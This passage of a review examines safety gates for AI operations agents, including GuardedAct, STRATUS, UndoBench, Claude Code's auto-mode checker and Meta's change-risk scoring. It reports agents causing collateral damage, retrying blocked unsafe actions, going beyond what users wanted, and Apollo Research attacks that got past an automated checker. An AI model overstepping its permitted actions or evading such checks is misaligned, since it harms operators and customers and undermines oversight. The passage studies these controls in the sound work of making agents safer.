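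A panel also can't supply facts that no system has recorded. If the television advert appears only in a chat message that the reviewers don't receive, seven models are as likely to miss it as one. The panel may also be unavailable during a major outage, when the agent most needs a decision. He and Yu recommend an emergency override for people, with strong authentication and a review after every use. For the shop's restart, the freeze rule is cheaper to run and more predictable than a panel. The panel is worth the few seconds it takes for actions such as deleting backups, where a mistake is permanent and the engineers may not have thought of the right rule.

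## Testbed trials of checking an action before it runs

A fixed rule or a panel of models judges an action from a written request. Software can also predict what the action will do, by trying it on a copy of the system or comparing it with past repairs, before deciding whether to let it run. Two research groups have tested such software on small applications with injected faults, and both report fewer harmful repairs. Both systems also sent more than a third of their decisions to people, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the predictions.

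### GuardedAct's 500 trials

During an incident, GuardedAct, whose weighted-sum formula for blast radius appeared earlier, first gathers a diagnosis, the dependency graph and recent telemetry. A language model then proposes a ranked list of repairs, choosing from five types: restarting a service, draining it (sending it no new requests), shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, or rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct simulates each proposal on a rough replica to estimate its blast radius. Finally, a gate runs the action or sends it to a person.

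*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* describes tests on a demonstration social network. GuardedAct's designers ran 500 trials, 100 for each of five injected faults: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, an invalid front-end setting and random network delay. A trial counted as a recovery if the system was healthy again within five minutes. The *collateral damage rate* was the share of previously healthy services that degraded after the repair.

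| Method | Recovered | Collateral damage | Mean time to recovery | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Model limited to the five actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| Full GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Collateral damage fell by 20.4 percentage points between the first row of the table and the last, and the list of five actions alone accounted for 11.4 of those points (56%). This is the table's most useful result for a team with little time, because the list needs no dependency graph, simulation or reviewer. The list also made recovery faster and more frequent.

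The simulation, the gate and the human reviewers together account for the other nine points, and the trials can't separate their effects. The designers removed the parts one at a time but reported only the effect on recovery. The recovery figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, but in another test, loosening it until only 5% of actions went to people raised recovery to 94%. The two changes should give nearly the same result, since removing the gate only lets the last 5% of actions skip human review too.

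The recovery times also appear to exclude the wait for reviewers. The full system took 8.8 seconds longer on average than the list alone, and the simulation accounts for 8.2 of those seconds. If a third of the trials had each included a two-minute wait for a reviewer, the average would have risen by 40 seconds. Either the reviewers answered almost instantly or the average excludes the trials that needed them. The paper doesn't identify the reviewers or report their decisions.

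The trials also lack a comparison in which nobody repairs anything. A memory leak can spread to healthy services by itself, so some of the "collateral damage" may come from the original fault. This affects all four methods, so the ranking is probably right, but the percentages may be too high.

### A gate that never stops a rollback

GuardedAct's gate calculates a *rollback confidence* for each proposed action *a*:

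*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) / *B*max) × (1 − *r*(*a*))

*B* is the action's blast radius, and *B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the same incident. The reversibility score *r* depends only on the type of action. The designers set it from 30 hand-labelled recovery records, at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration, 0.45 for rate limiting, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for restarting. By default, an action runs automatically if its *RC* is at least 0.6.

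No action's blast radius can exceed *B*max, so the fraction is at most 1 and *RC* is at least *r*. A configuration rollback therefore always scores at least 0.90 and always runs, however many services it could harm. To stop one, an operator would have to set the threshold above 0.90, and the gate would then send nearly every other action to a person. According to the paper's abstract, the gate runs only low-risk actions automatically, but the formula doesn't use the low, medium and high risk labels. In the shop, a rollback might restore an old limit on connections to the inventory database and stop checkout at the height of the sale. An engineer could reverse it in a minute, but the shop would lose that minute's orders.

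The score also depends on which other actions the model proposes. In the earlier example, restarting the database had a blast radius of 0.795 and rolling back its settings had one of 0.055. The restart is the worse of the two, so its *RC* is 0.10 and it goes to a person for approval. The rollback scores 0.99 and runs. Suppose the shop has grown, and the model also proposes draining the gateway that every page uses, with a blast radius of 2.0. The restart's *RC* then rises to 0.64, which is enough for it to run without approval, even though the restart itself hasn't changed.

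The opposite problem occurs when the model proposes only one action. That action's blast radius is then *B*max by definition, so *RC* equals *r*. The gate would page an engineer at night to approve a restart of the receipt service that hardly anyone would notice. The designers could easily fix both problems by taking *B*max from past incidents, so that it stays constant across incidents, and by adding an absolute limit on blast radius that also applies to rollbacks.

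### Fewer false repairs, or fewer repairs

The system by Dai and colleagues does have a separate limit on blast radius, one of the three risk limits described earlier. It takes the actions that pass all three limits and ranks them by predicted value. Most of that prediction comes from the outcomes of similar past incidents, and the rest from a learned model designed to give lower values to actions with few recorded examples. The system runs the top-ranked action only if its predicted value is higher than the estimated benefit of asking a person. It can also wait for more evidence or do nothing.

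The trial ran the new system on Train Ticket with 11 types of fault, each injected into a single service. A *false repair* is an action that fails or makes the incident worse. The new system had a false repair rate of 11.2%, compared with 18.3% for a runbook that always applied the standard repair, and it escalated 36.5% of decisions to people. It resolved 78.6% of incidents, compared with 76.1% for the runbook, but the 78.6% includes incidents that people resolved after an escalation.

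A system can lower its false repair rate just by acting less often, because a decision that goes to a person can't count as a false repair. The last column in the table adjusts for this, assuming that the published rates cover all decisions, as the definition used in training implies.

| Version | Escalated | False repairs, all decisions | False repairs, decisions not escalated (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
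| Runbook | 0% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Language model without a gate | 0% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Full system | 36.5% | 11.2% | 17.6% |
| Without the risk limits | 3.8% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| One combined risk score | 15.2% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| Fixed escalation threshold | 43.8% | 12.4% | 22.1% |

Most of the advantage over the runbook disappears in the last column. The risk limits still seem to help, and so does adjusting the escalation threshold to the situation. Combining the three risks into one score makes almost no difference. Two further removal tests are harder to interpret because the paper gives no escalation rates for them. False repairs rose to 15.8% without the comparison to past incidents and to 14.1% without the pessimism about rare actions.

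Dai and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They retuned their system and four alternatives so that each escalated about 34% of decisions. Their system then had a false repair rate of 11.4%, while the alternatives had rates between 13.8% and 14.8%. This is good evidence that their system is better than the other four at choosing which decisions to escalate. But the comparison didn't include the runbook. A runbook that escalated a random 34.5% of its decisions would have a false repair rate of about 12.0%, lower than all four alternatives and close to their system.

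The rate may understate the system's benefit because it counts a failed restart of a payment service the same as a cache-clearing that did nothing. The risk limits are meant to prevent the first kind of failure, so the system's remaining mistakes could well be milder than the runbook's, but the paper doesn't break down false repairs by severity.

The system also exceeded its budget for false repairs. Dai and colleagues set the budget at 10% during training and call it a hard requirement, but the actual rate was 11.2%. The rate varied by only about 0.3 points across five training runs, so the excess wasn't due to chance. With a budget of 5% the rate was 7.8%, and with a budget of 20% it was 16.2%. Training enforces the budget only on average and only on past records, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a formal guarantee. An operator who can accept no more than 10% should therefore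 set a stricter budget and measure the result.

Those past records are partly artificial. The outcomes are real because every action ran on a fresh copy of Train Ticket, but a program simulating an operator chose the actions, and it chose at random a quarter of the time. Random choices make good training data because they show what bad repairs do. A company's own incident records would contain few random choices because engineers pick repairs deliberately, so a system trained on those records might be less reliable at judging the actions it most needs to reject.

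### Short lists of permitted actions

If a short list of actions accounts for more than half of GuardedAct's gain, a better list might achieve more. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) gives an agent seven actions. Five match GuardedAct's fairly closely, though a "circuit break", which cuts off an unstable dependency, replaces shifting traffic. The other two restore traffic after a drain and change how many copies of a service are running. Each action has a stated way of dealing with failure. The software can repeat a restart or reverse a change in the number of copies, and it requires any plan that drains a service to include restoring the traffic. The list excludes irreversible actions, and adding one requires special permission from an operator.

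The agent writes its plan in this small vocabulary, and a separate program checks the plan before running it. The program rejects steps that target services outside the affected group or conflict with another repair. It returns the specific reason, and the agent gets up to three attempts. In one version, another model also reviews the plan.

In simulated incidents, an agent with ordinary command-line tools caused harm 77% of the time. The list and its checks reduced this to 24%, and adding the reviewing model reduced it to 4%. On a live test application, the agent with ordinary tools caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents. Bindschaedler observed no harm in 30 incidents with the list or in 50 with the list and the reviewer. Because these samples are small, the true rates could be as high as 12% with the list alone and 7% with both.

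An action counts as harmful if it makes response times or errors more than 10% worse for more than 30 seconds, ignoring the first five seconds. Recovery after a restart took a median of 30.3 seconds, so a typical restart could take a service down completely and still not count as harm. This definition is reasonable for studying lasting damage, but the shop would lose half a minute of orders during the sale.

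Both systems' lists include restarting because it fixes many faults, but they don't distinguish good restarts from bad ones. The shop's agent could restart the inventory database at 3 p.m. using only permitted actions. Lists also leave out repairs that an incident may need, such as switching to a standby database. Bindschaedler allows companies to add such actions if they specify how to undo them.

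Judgments about how easily an action can be undone can differ. Bindschaedler treats a rate limit as mechanically reversible and a configuration rollback as needing planned compensation. GuardedAct instead scores the rollback (0.90) as more reversible than the rate limit (0.45). Both views are defensible, since a rate limit is easy to remove but the requests it rejected are lost. A company adopting either system should check these ratings against its own services.

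### Undoing a repair that failed

Another approach is to let the agent try a repair and undo it if the system gets worse, as in *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Before each attempt, the STRATUS agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates a severity score from the number of active alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. If the score has gone up, the agent undoes the commands in reverse order and tries something else.

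The severity provably never ends up higher than it was when the agent started, as long as only one agent changes the system at a time and undoing an attempt restores the earlier state exactly. This is because an attempt that raises the severity is reversed, and any other attempt is kept.

STRATUS with GPT-4o solved nine of 13 repair problems (69.2%). It solved two (15.4%) without retries, and three (23.1%) when it retried without undoing the previous attempt. Failed repairs evidently leave the system in a state that makes the next attempt fail. The sample is tiny, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

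The guarantee covers only the state between attempts. In one of their examples, a bad software update raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the agent reverses it. This counts as no change in the proof, although customers would experience the higher severity. Chen and colleagues found that more than 30% of problems needed at least five retries, and the average problem took over 13 minutes. In the shop, each failed attempt might mean another minute without orders, and undoing the attempt would not recover them.

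Exact undo is also a lot to assume. It works well for settings that Kubernetes manages, because the agent can save the old definition and restore it. STRATUS also replaces some destructive commands with safer ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and effects on outside systems are harder to undo. If a restart interrupts a payment, restoring the payment service's settings won't show whether the customer's bank took the money.

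*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines this uncertainty by testing agents on a fault in which a server carries out a command but its reply gets lost, so the agent can't tell whether to repeat it. Each task ran twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with the fault. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but with the fault they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they had completed normally. With simple retries, 53.3% of trials ended with a duplicate effect, such as charging a card twice.

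Two newer commercial models had the same problem. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81.0% of normal runs but recovered in only 21.1% of those tasks, and GLM-5.2 completed 77.1% but recovered in only 21.9%. An effective remedy was to have servers check *idempotency keys*, labels that let a server recognize a repeated command and ignore it. When the agents attached keys, the commercial models recovered in 33.2% of tasks if only some servers checked them, and in 97.2%, with no duplicates, if every server did.

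Changes interrupted halfway were the hardest to recover from. On four multi-step workflows, simple retries and idempotency keys never led to a recovery. Agents that inspected the system before retrying recovered in 25.9% of cases, but all of these recoveries were in one cloud deployment workflow. In a Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. A restart that kills the conversion of the shop's stock table could leave a similar half-finished state. Sah and colleagues used imitations of business systems with one fault per run, so the percentages may not apply to real systems. But the distinction between faults before, during and after a change is useful for designing an undo feature.

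### Changes between the check and the action

GuardedAct's simulation takes about eight seconds, and a human approval may take several minutes. In that time an engineer may start work on the same database, or the freeze may begin. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between check and action with 16 infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting an unused file or granting someone a role. When they forced another change into the gap, checking before acting led to unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as not checking at all. When other changes arrived at random moments, the rate was at most 0.2%, because the gap lasted well under a millisecond, far less than the wait for a human approval.

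The remedy is to repeat the check as part of the action itself, so that nothing can happen in between. Blocking the action if anything about the resource had changed prevented every unsafe write in the main tests, but it also blocked 80% of the cases where the change was harmless. Rechecking only the facts that made the action safe blocked none of those harmless cases and was just as effective against the dangers its rules covered. However, it missed all five extra dangers that its rules didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired in the meantime.

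Zheng and colleagues also found that the wording of a refusal affects the agent's next action. When the message included only the fact that the resource had changed, and the agent reread a possibly outdated copy, it retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, this fell to 1.6%. The models were small, but a gate can easily return "blocked: sale freeze active until midnight" instead of "permission denied". This is also a simple way to give the agent context when it needs it.

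### The cost of asking a person

Sending a third of decisions to people delays actions, gives engineers extra work and makes review less careful. GuardedAct's designers measured something close to the delay by raising the gate's threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. Harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions going to people rose from 5% to 80%, and recovery fell from 94% to 65%. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, where people review 28% to 50% of actions.

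In the trials by Dai and colleagues, more escalation had the opposite effect. When a tighter budget raised escalation from 18.4% to 48.2%, the success rate rose from 76.8% to 80.3%. The results probably differ because GuardedAct's trials count only recoveries within five minutes as successes, while Dai and colleagues count any incident that a person resolves. A shop that loses orders every minute should expect something closer to GuardedAct's result.

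To limit the extra work, Dai and colleagues let their system escalate less as engineers get busier. It escalated 27.8% of decisions at a load of 0.5 on their scale, but only 2.8% at 0.8. A version with a fixed threshold escalated 37.1% and 7.2% at the same loads. Escalating less protects engineers' attention, but the system then acts almost entirely alone when they are busiest, which could easily be during a major outage or the biggest sale of the year, when a mistake does the most damage. The system also considers the importance of the business activity, which should make it escalate more. The paper doesn't report how many false repairs occur under high load, and a company should find out before using a rule like this.

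The third drawback is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the tool's permission prompts and calls the problem "approval fatigue". A newer Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands that users are right to approve.

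The newer post also describes a direct test of this, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. If 35 of an agent's actions went to reviewers like these and ten were harmful, the reviewers would stop one or two of the ten.

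The result probably exaggerates the problem for infrastructure work. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, and an on-call engineer may see a handful of requests a night instead of dozens an hour. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even the fresh testers missed more than four in five, so making prompts rarer won't solve the problem alone. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention to one meaningful decision than to many small ones. The shop's engineer would be better off approving a whole repair plan that states which services depend on the database than approving each command separately.

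Anthropic tested an earlier version of its automated checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the checker missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

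The same post contains some of the most direct evidence that operational context helps. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the checker, Anthropic improved it mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. On a separate set of attacks that the company had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were artificial and concerned coding, and other improvements may have contributed. The information went to the checker, not the agent. This fits the results of the GuardedAct trials, where the agent received the dependency graph in every version but the damage fell most when something outside the model narrowed its choices.

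### What small test applications leave out

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of operations agents are too easy because they inject one fault into an otherwise clean system. Its benchmark has 90 problems, some of which involve failing hardware, several faults at once or unrelated minor disturbances. Agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems, depending on the model and software, and results differed by up to 40% between types of failure. In one problem, a brief shortage of processor time in a hotel booking application sets off a self-sustaining flood of retries, like the overloads described earlier. A simulator like GuardedAct's would probably not predict this, because the retries aren't in the telemetry it replays.

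Injected faults can also disappear for artificial reasons. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS dealt with eight problems by restarting the failing programs one after another. This worked because the fault-injection tool no longer recognized a program after its restart. Chen and colleagues point out that a real misconfiguration or a broken disk would survive a restart. A testbed with this flaw rewards restarts, which the shop's agent should be careful with.

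Short observation periods also make repairs look better. Dai and colleagues count a repair as successful if the measurements recover within 60 seconds, and GuardedAct's trials require three healthy readings ten seconds apart. Gao and colleagues' durability checks are a better model because they restart services to see whether repairs survive. None of GuardedAct's five actions deletes anything, so its results don't cover the kind of damage in the PocketOS and Replit cases.

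Train Ticket, with 41 services, is also too small to reproduce the rare, very wide failures that a blast-radius check should prevent. In traces from Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that a single restart typically affects eight services, but one in a hundred affects 59 or more. The simulators and risk models in these trials also worked from far more complete dependency graphs than most companies have.

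The trials also used old models. GuardedAct used one at the level of GPT-4, Bindschaedler used GPT-4, and STRATUS used GPT-4o. Current models would probably choose better repairs without any check, so the gap between direct execution (25.6%) and checked execution (5.2%) may now be smaller.

The test applications also have no real customers. GuardedAct's score has no input for a freeze or a sale. The system by Dai and colleagues does use a measure of business criticality, but its value comes from the experiment, not from a business. If the inventory database slowed at 3 p.m. on the day of the sale, a one-minute restart would count as a clean recovery in either set of trials, as long as the other services were healthy afterwards.

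## Company records: scoring changes instead of freezing everything

Companies usually protect their busiest days with a change freeze. A few have published the results of more selective approaches, and Meta has published the most. Its software scores each proposed code change by how likely it is to cause an outage, and during sensitive periods Meta holds back only the high-scoring changes. These records cover hundreds of thousands of real changes, far more than any of the testbed trials, but they concern code that is checked before release, not commands that an agent runs on a live database.

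### Why companies freeze changes

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons for freezes at Meta. During holidays and special events, an outage affects more people and does more harm to the company's reputation. At weekends and over holidays, fewer engineers are around to fix one. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Amazon's Prime Video freezes changes around NFL games and Premier League matches because a fault is hard to repair while millions of people are watching.

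An agent would benefit from knowing the reason for a freeze. If the freeze protects customers, the agent should avoid anything that might interrupt service. If it protects a small weekend team, paging the duty engineer about every decision would add to the work the freeze is meant to limit. Stating the reason in the freeze notice would also make it easier to decide whether a restart counts as a change.

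Freezes cause a lot of unnecessary delay because nearly all the changes they block are harmless. Meta's early "red zone" freezes stopped every change unless an engineer obtained an exception, and engineers objected that this held up work on internal tools that no customer would notice. At Prime Video, freezes delay new features, leave a backlog of changes and force teams to make special arrangements for urgent updates. Kurup and colleagues estimate that about 5% of Prime Video's production changes cause an incident serious enough for a formal review, so a full freeze blocks about 19 harmless changes for every harmful one. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Meta's changes that cause outages at about two in a thousand, or roughly 499 harmless changes for every harmful one. The companies count incidents differently, so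 the gap between these figures may be a poor guide to whose code is safer.

### Fewer outages, or later ones?

Kurup and colleagues state that freezes prevent failures, but they don't measure this, and a freeze could just postpone them. Suppose a company releases 100 changes a day and two in a thousand cause an outage. A ten-day freeze holds back 1,000 changes, which would have caused about two outages. If engineers release the same changes unaltered a week later, the company can expect about two outages then.

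Postponing changes may still be worthwhile. If an outage costs ten times as much during a sale as in a quiet week, moving both outages to the quiet week saves 90% of their cost. To reduce the *number* of outages, though, teams have to do something with the changes while they wait, such as test them more. A backlog could even make matters worse, because a faulty change is harder to find when many go out together.

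According to Mockus and colleagues, Meta's weekend freezes mainly delay outages until weekdays, when the people who wrote the code are at work. Its long end-of-year freezes can also make changes safer, because engineers may learn why the system held a change and how they could reduce its risk.

The closest evidence on whether this works comes from Meta's winter freeze of 2023. A statistical model held 16% of changes, and developers released about a third of those anyway after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more changes went out and outages fell by 52%, so outages per released change fell by about two thirds. The cost of dealing with outages fell by 47%.

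This is encouraging, but it compares one kind of freeze with another, so it can't show what would have happened with no freeze. Meta's testing or staffing may also have improved during the year, and a holiday count leaves out any outage that a held change caused in late January. Still, Meta released more changes than the year before, so it didn't get fewer outages just by releasing less. The most likely explanation is that the model was better at choosing which changes to hold, perhaps with some help from other improvements.

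A better test would count outages both during the freeze and for several weeks afterwards, and compare the total with similar periods without a freeze. A company with many independent teams could assign the freeze to some of them at random.

A freeze that suits developers may be too strict for an infrastructure agent, because a new feature can usually wait until January, but delaying a repair leaves the fault in place.

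### From chosen folders to a risk score

Meta first moved away from full freezes by asking experts which folders of code were the most dangerous. Mockus and colleagues checked this method against past data and found that it would have held 27.3% of changes and caught about 38% of those that caused outages. A simple model that scored individual files would have caught 56% while holding the same number of changes, and one that scored the whole change would have caught 60.8%. The strongest predictor was whether earlier changes to the same files had caused an outage.

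Some of the other patterns the model learned were misleading. More reviewers and better test coverage went with higher risk, almost certainly because engineers check dangerous code more carefully. Meta couldn't deploy a model whose scores seemed to discourage testing, so it looked for other predictors that worked equally well. A company that trains a model on its agents' past actions could run into the same problem. For example, if only the riskiest restarts need human approval, approval will appear to predict outages.

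These models couldn't take the code itself into account, so they might flag a change that only added a comment because it touched a dangerous file. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) therefore fine-tuned language models on past changes, some of which had caused outages, to produce an early version of Meta's Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed code change). They tested it on 181,052 changes from the second half of 2023, 305 of which had caused outages. The table compares the best version with the statistical model then in use, at the three levels of strictness that Meta used in freezes.

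| Freeze level | Riskiest changes held | Outages caught by the older model | Outages caught by the fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Moderate | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| High, such as Black Friday | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

At the moderate level, the language model would have held about 18,100 changes to catch 129 harmful ones, or roughly 140 for each outage. A full freeze holds all 181,052. The developer of a held change can wait for the freeze to end, make the change safer, or give a reason for releasing it.

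Fine-tuning the language model on which changes had caused trouble at Meta helped more than its general training on code. When Abreu and colleagues used the same model without fine-tuning and trained only a small classifier on its output, the system caught 22.6% of outages at the moderate level, fewer than the older model.

Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) credits the score with eliminating major code freezes. During one partner event in 2024, developers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked. Meta says the impact on production was minimal but doesn't define "minimal". The same article also makes the smaller claim that some teams cut down their holiday freeze, and Meta's newer review system still checks whether a change falls under a freeze. Meta seems to have given up blanket holiday bans while keeping some selective ones.

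The score has been harder to explain than to calculate. Liu and colleagues report that engineers want to know why the system flagged their change, since they can't tell from a number what to fix. The researchers tried highlighting the parts of a change that the model weighted most heavily. In a set of changes that had caused outages, the two highest-weighted blocks contained the faulty lines 54% of the time and made up 26% of the changed lines. But of 55 pieces of feedback from engineers, 48 were negative. Some complained that the tool highlighted test files or routine code. Highlighted code may even have lowered the risk score. People with complaints are more likely to leave feedback, so this isn't a fair measure of usefulness. It does suggest that a risk score is a poor explanation for blocking an agent's action, whereas a fixed rule can at least return the condition that failed.

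### RADAR's different thresholds

By 2026, Meta had gone further and was using the score to decide which changes could go out without any human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Meta built it because reviewers were in short supply. Changes per developer had risen by 51% over a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of that growth, and a falling share of changes received a review within 24 hours.

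RADAR ranks changes by risk and sets its cutoffs as percentiles. "P5" means only the safest 5% of changes qualify, and "P50" means the safest half do. Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Of 10,000 changes at Meta, about 20 would cause an outage. Flagging the riskiest 1,000 would catch 12 of those and 988 harmless changes. The other 9,000 would still include eight that cause outages, so some risk remains among the cleared changes even with a good score.

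The cutoff depends on who or what wrote the change.

| Source of the change | Default cutoff | Main additional checks |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Safest 5% | The author's role and on-call duties, banned files and phrases, review by a language model |
| An AI agent or bot not on the approved list | Safest 20% | An accepted source, review by a language model |
| An AI agent doing a task on the approved list | Safest 50% | The task's safety record, a daily limit, review by a language model |
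| A program that makes one fixed mechanical edit | None | People vet the program once, not each change |

Meta trusts AI agents more than people with some changes because the agents' tasks are narrow, such as removing unused code or fixing style errors, and each task has a record. People's changes are more varied, so their past changes are a weaker guide to the next one. To qualify for this trust, an agent's task must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, had few reversals and human rejections, and produced a minimum number of changes. Meta permanently blocks some tasks that have caused incidents. Organisations within Meta can choose their own cutoffs, and one has effectively switched the score off for bots and relies on the language model's review.

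That review must have a confidence score of at least eight out of ten and place every part of the change in a safe category. An approved change from a bot then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720, or 62%. Engineers later reversed the released changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth of that for other changes. Median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that the other changes took more than three times as long.

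RADAR accepts the changes that looked safest to begin with, so the figure of one fiftieth doesn't mean that automatic review makes a change 50 times safer. In the tests by Abreu and colleagues, the safest half of changes caused only 11.5% of the outages, so they were about an eighth as likely to cause one as the riskier half. Much of RADAR's advantage could come from this sorting, and more from the exclusion of sensitive code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. Meta could measure what human review adds by sending a random half of the eligible changes to people and comparing the incidents in the two halves.

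Adams and colleagues also report that relaxing a cutoff from the safest 25% to the safest 50% wasn't associated with more harm. The relaxation may well have been safe, but their figures aren't enough to establish that. They give an approval rate of 60.3% after the relaxation but none from before it, and their incident figures cover the whole rollout.

Meta ran a randomized trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. Some changes went through the usual process, while the others got an additional expert reviewer and a warning that the change's author could override. These additions raised the share of changes that ended up below the high-risk line by 9.56% and lengthened review by only 0.45%. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence than RADAR's comparison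 that the process itself changed something, although a lower risk score doesn't necessarily mean fewer outages. The trial also suggests that a company can focus reviewers' attention on risky changes with little added review time.

### Prime Video's classifier and a language model

Kurup and colleagues wanted a score that would work for new projects and wouldn't use information about individual developers. They collected 2,980 Prime Video changes, 149 of which (5%) had caused incidents. They extracted 28 features from each change, such as how deeply the code's conditions are nested, and used them to train XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same task, along with the change, its description, the extracted features, some business context and six labelled examples.

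Comparing the methods requires two measures. *Recall* is the share of harmful changes that a method flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged changes that are harmful. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmful changes caught, of 50 | Total flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
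| XGBoost | 0.788 | 0.926 | 0.846 | about 39 | about 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.779 | 0.157 | 0.261 | about 39 | about 248 |

The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 changes, 50 of them harmful. Both methods catch about 39 of the harmful changes, but the classifier raises three false alarms while the language model raises about 209. An engineer who reviewed every change the language model flagged would mostly be reviewing harmless ones.

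The language model had no fair chance to learn what counts as risky at Prime Video. It saw six examples, while the classifier learned from about 2,700 in each round of testing, and Kurup and colleagues also tuned the classifier's cutoff. Meta's results also suggest that local training matters, since its language models became useful only after training on local outages. Today's models may do considerably better, since Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old and moving to it from Sonnet 3.7 raised F1 from 0.216 to 0.261. Kurup and colleagues didn't compare the model with and without the business context, so their results don't show whether that context helped.

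There are also reasons to doubt the classifier's score. The data included only 149 harmful changes, so a few different outcomes would change the score noticeably. Kurup and colleagues split the data at random rather than by date, and some of the 149 changes apparently came from the same code review. Related changes could therefore have been in both the training and test data, which would make the task easier than predicting future incidents. A simpler statistical model scored only 0.145 on the same features, which is unusually far below the classifier. On a larger public dataset from Apache software projects, XGBoost scored 0.771, which is lower but still far above the language model's 0.222.

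Precision would also fall at a company with fewer harmful changes, so a company can't copy another's threshold and expect the same workload. If the classifier kept the same recall and false alarm rate, but only two changes in a thousand were harmful, about a third of the flagged changes would be harmful instead of 93%.

The complexity of the code predicted harm much better than the size of the change. Using only measures of size gave an F1 of 0.565, compared with 0.809 for measures of complexity. This is relevant to agents' commands because even a one-line edit can be dangerous in the wrong place, and a command such as a restart is just as short.

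Prime Video plans to use the score to flag changes for people rather than block them automatically. The next step is a trial during live events in which the system only records its predictions, so there is no evidence yet that it can shorten a freeze safely.

### A bank's rules and its records

ING, a multinational bank based in Amsterdam, relies more on service records and change tickets. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank's change management software gives every planned change a risk score from 0 to 100. The software uses rules to estimate the chance of failure, from facts such as the number of affected services and past incidents, and the possible damage, from facts such as the service's availability rating and how easily the bank could recover. A score of 60 or more means high risk. People still approve every change.

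The score can only be as accurate as the tickets and the configuration management database it draws on. In the shop, the inventory database's outdated "medium" rating would lower the score, and so would a ticket that left out checkout.

Kapel and colleagues compared these rules with models that learned from a year of the bank's records. The records covered about 175,000 changes, and about 2.4% of them had caused a high-priority incident. They trained the models on eight months of data, tuned them on two and tested them on the last two, which is more realistic than a random split.

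| Method | Weighted recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's rules | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| LightGBM | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| LightGBM with team records | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

LightGBM is another method that combines decision trees. Kapel and colleagues consider it the best, mainly because of its weighted recall. This measure averages the recall for harmful and harmless changes in proportion to their numbers, so by their formula it equals the share of all changes that the model classified correctly. A program that called every change safe would catch no harmful changes and still score about 0.98. Kapel and colleagues also describe giving severe incidents extra weight. If those weights apply here, the same program would score roughly 0.9, still level with the learned models.

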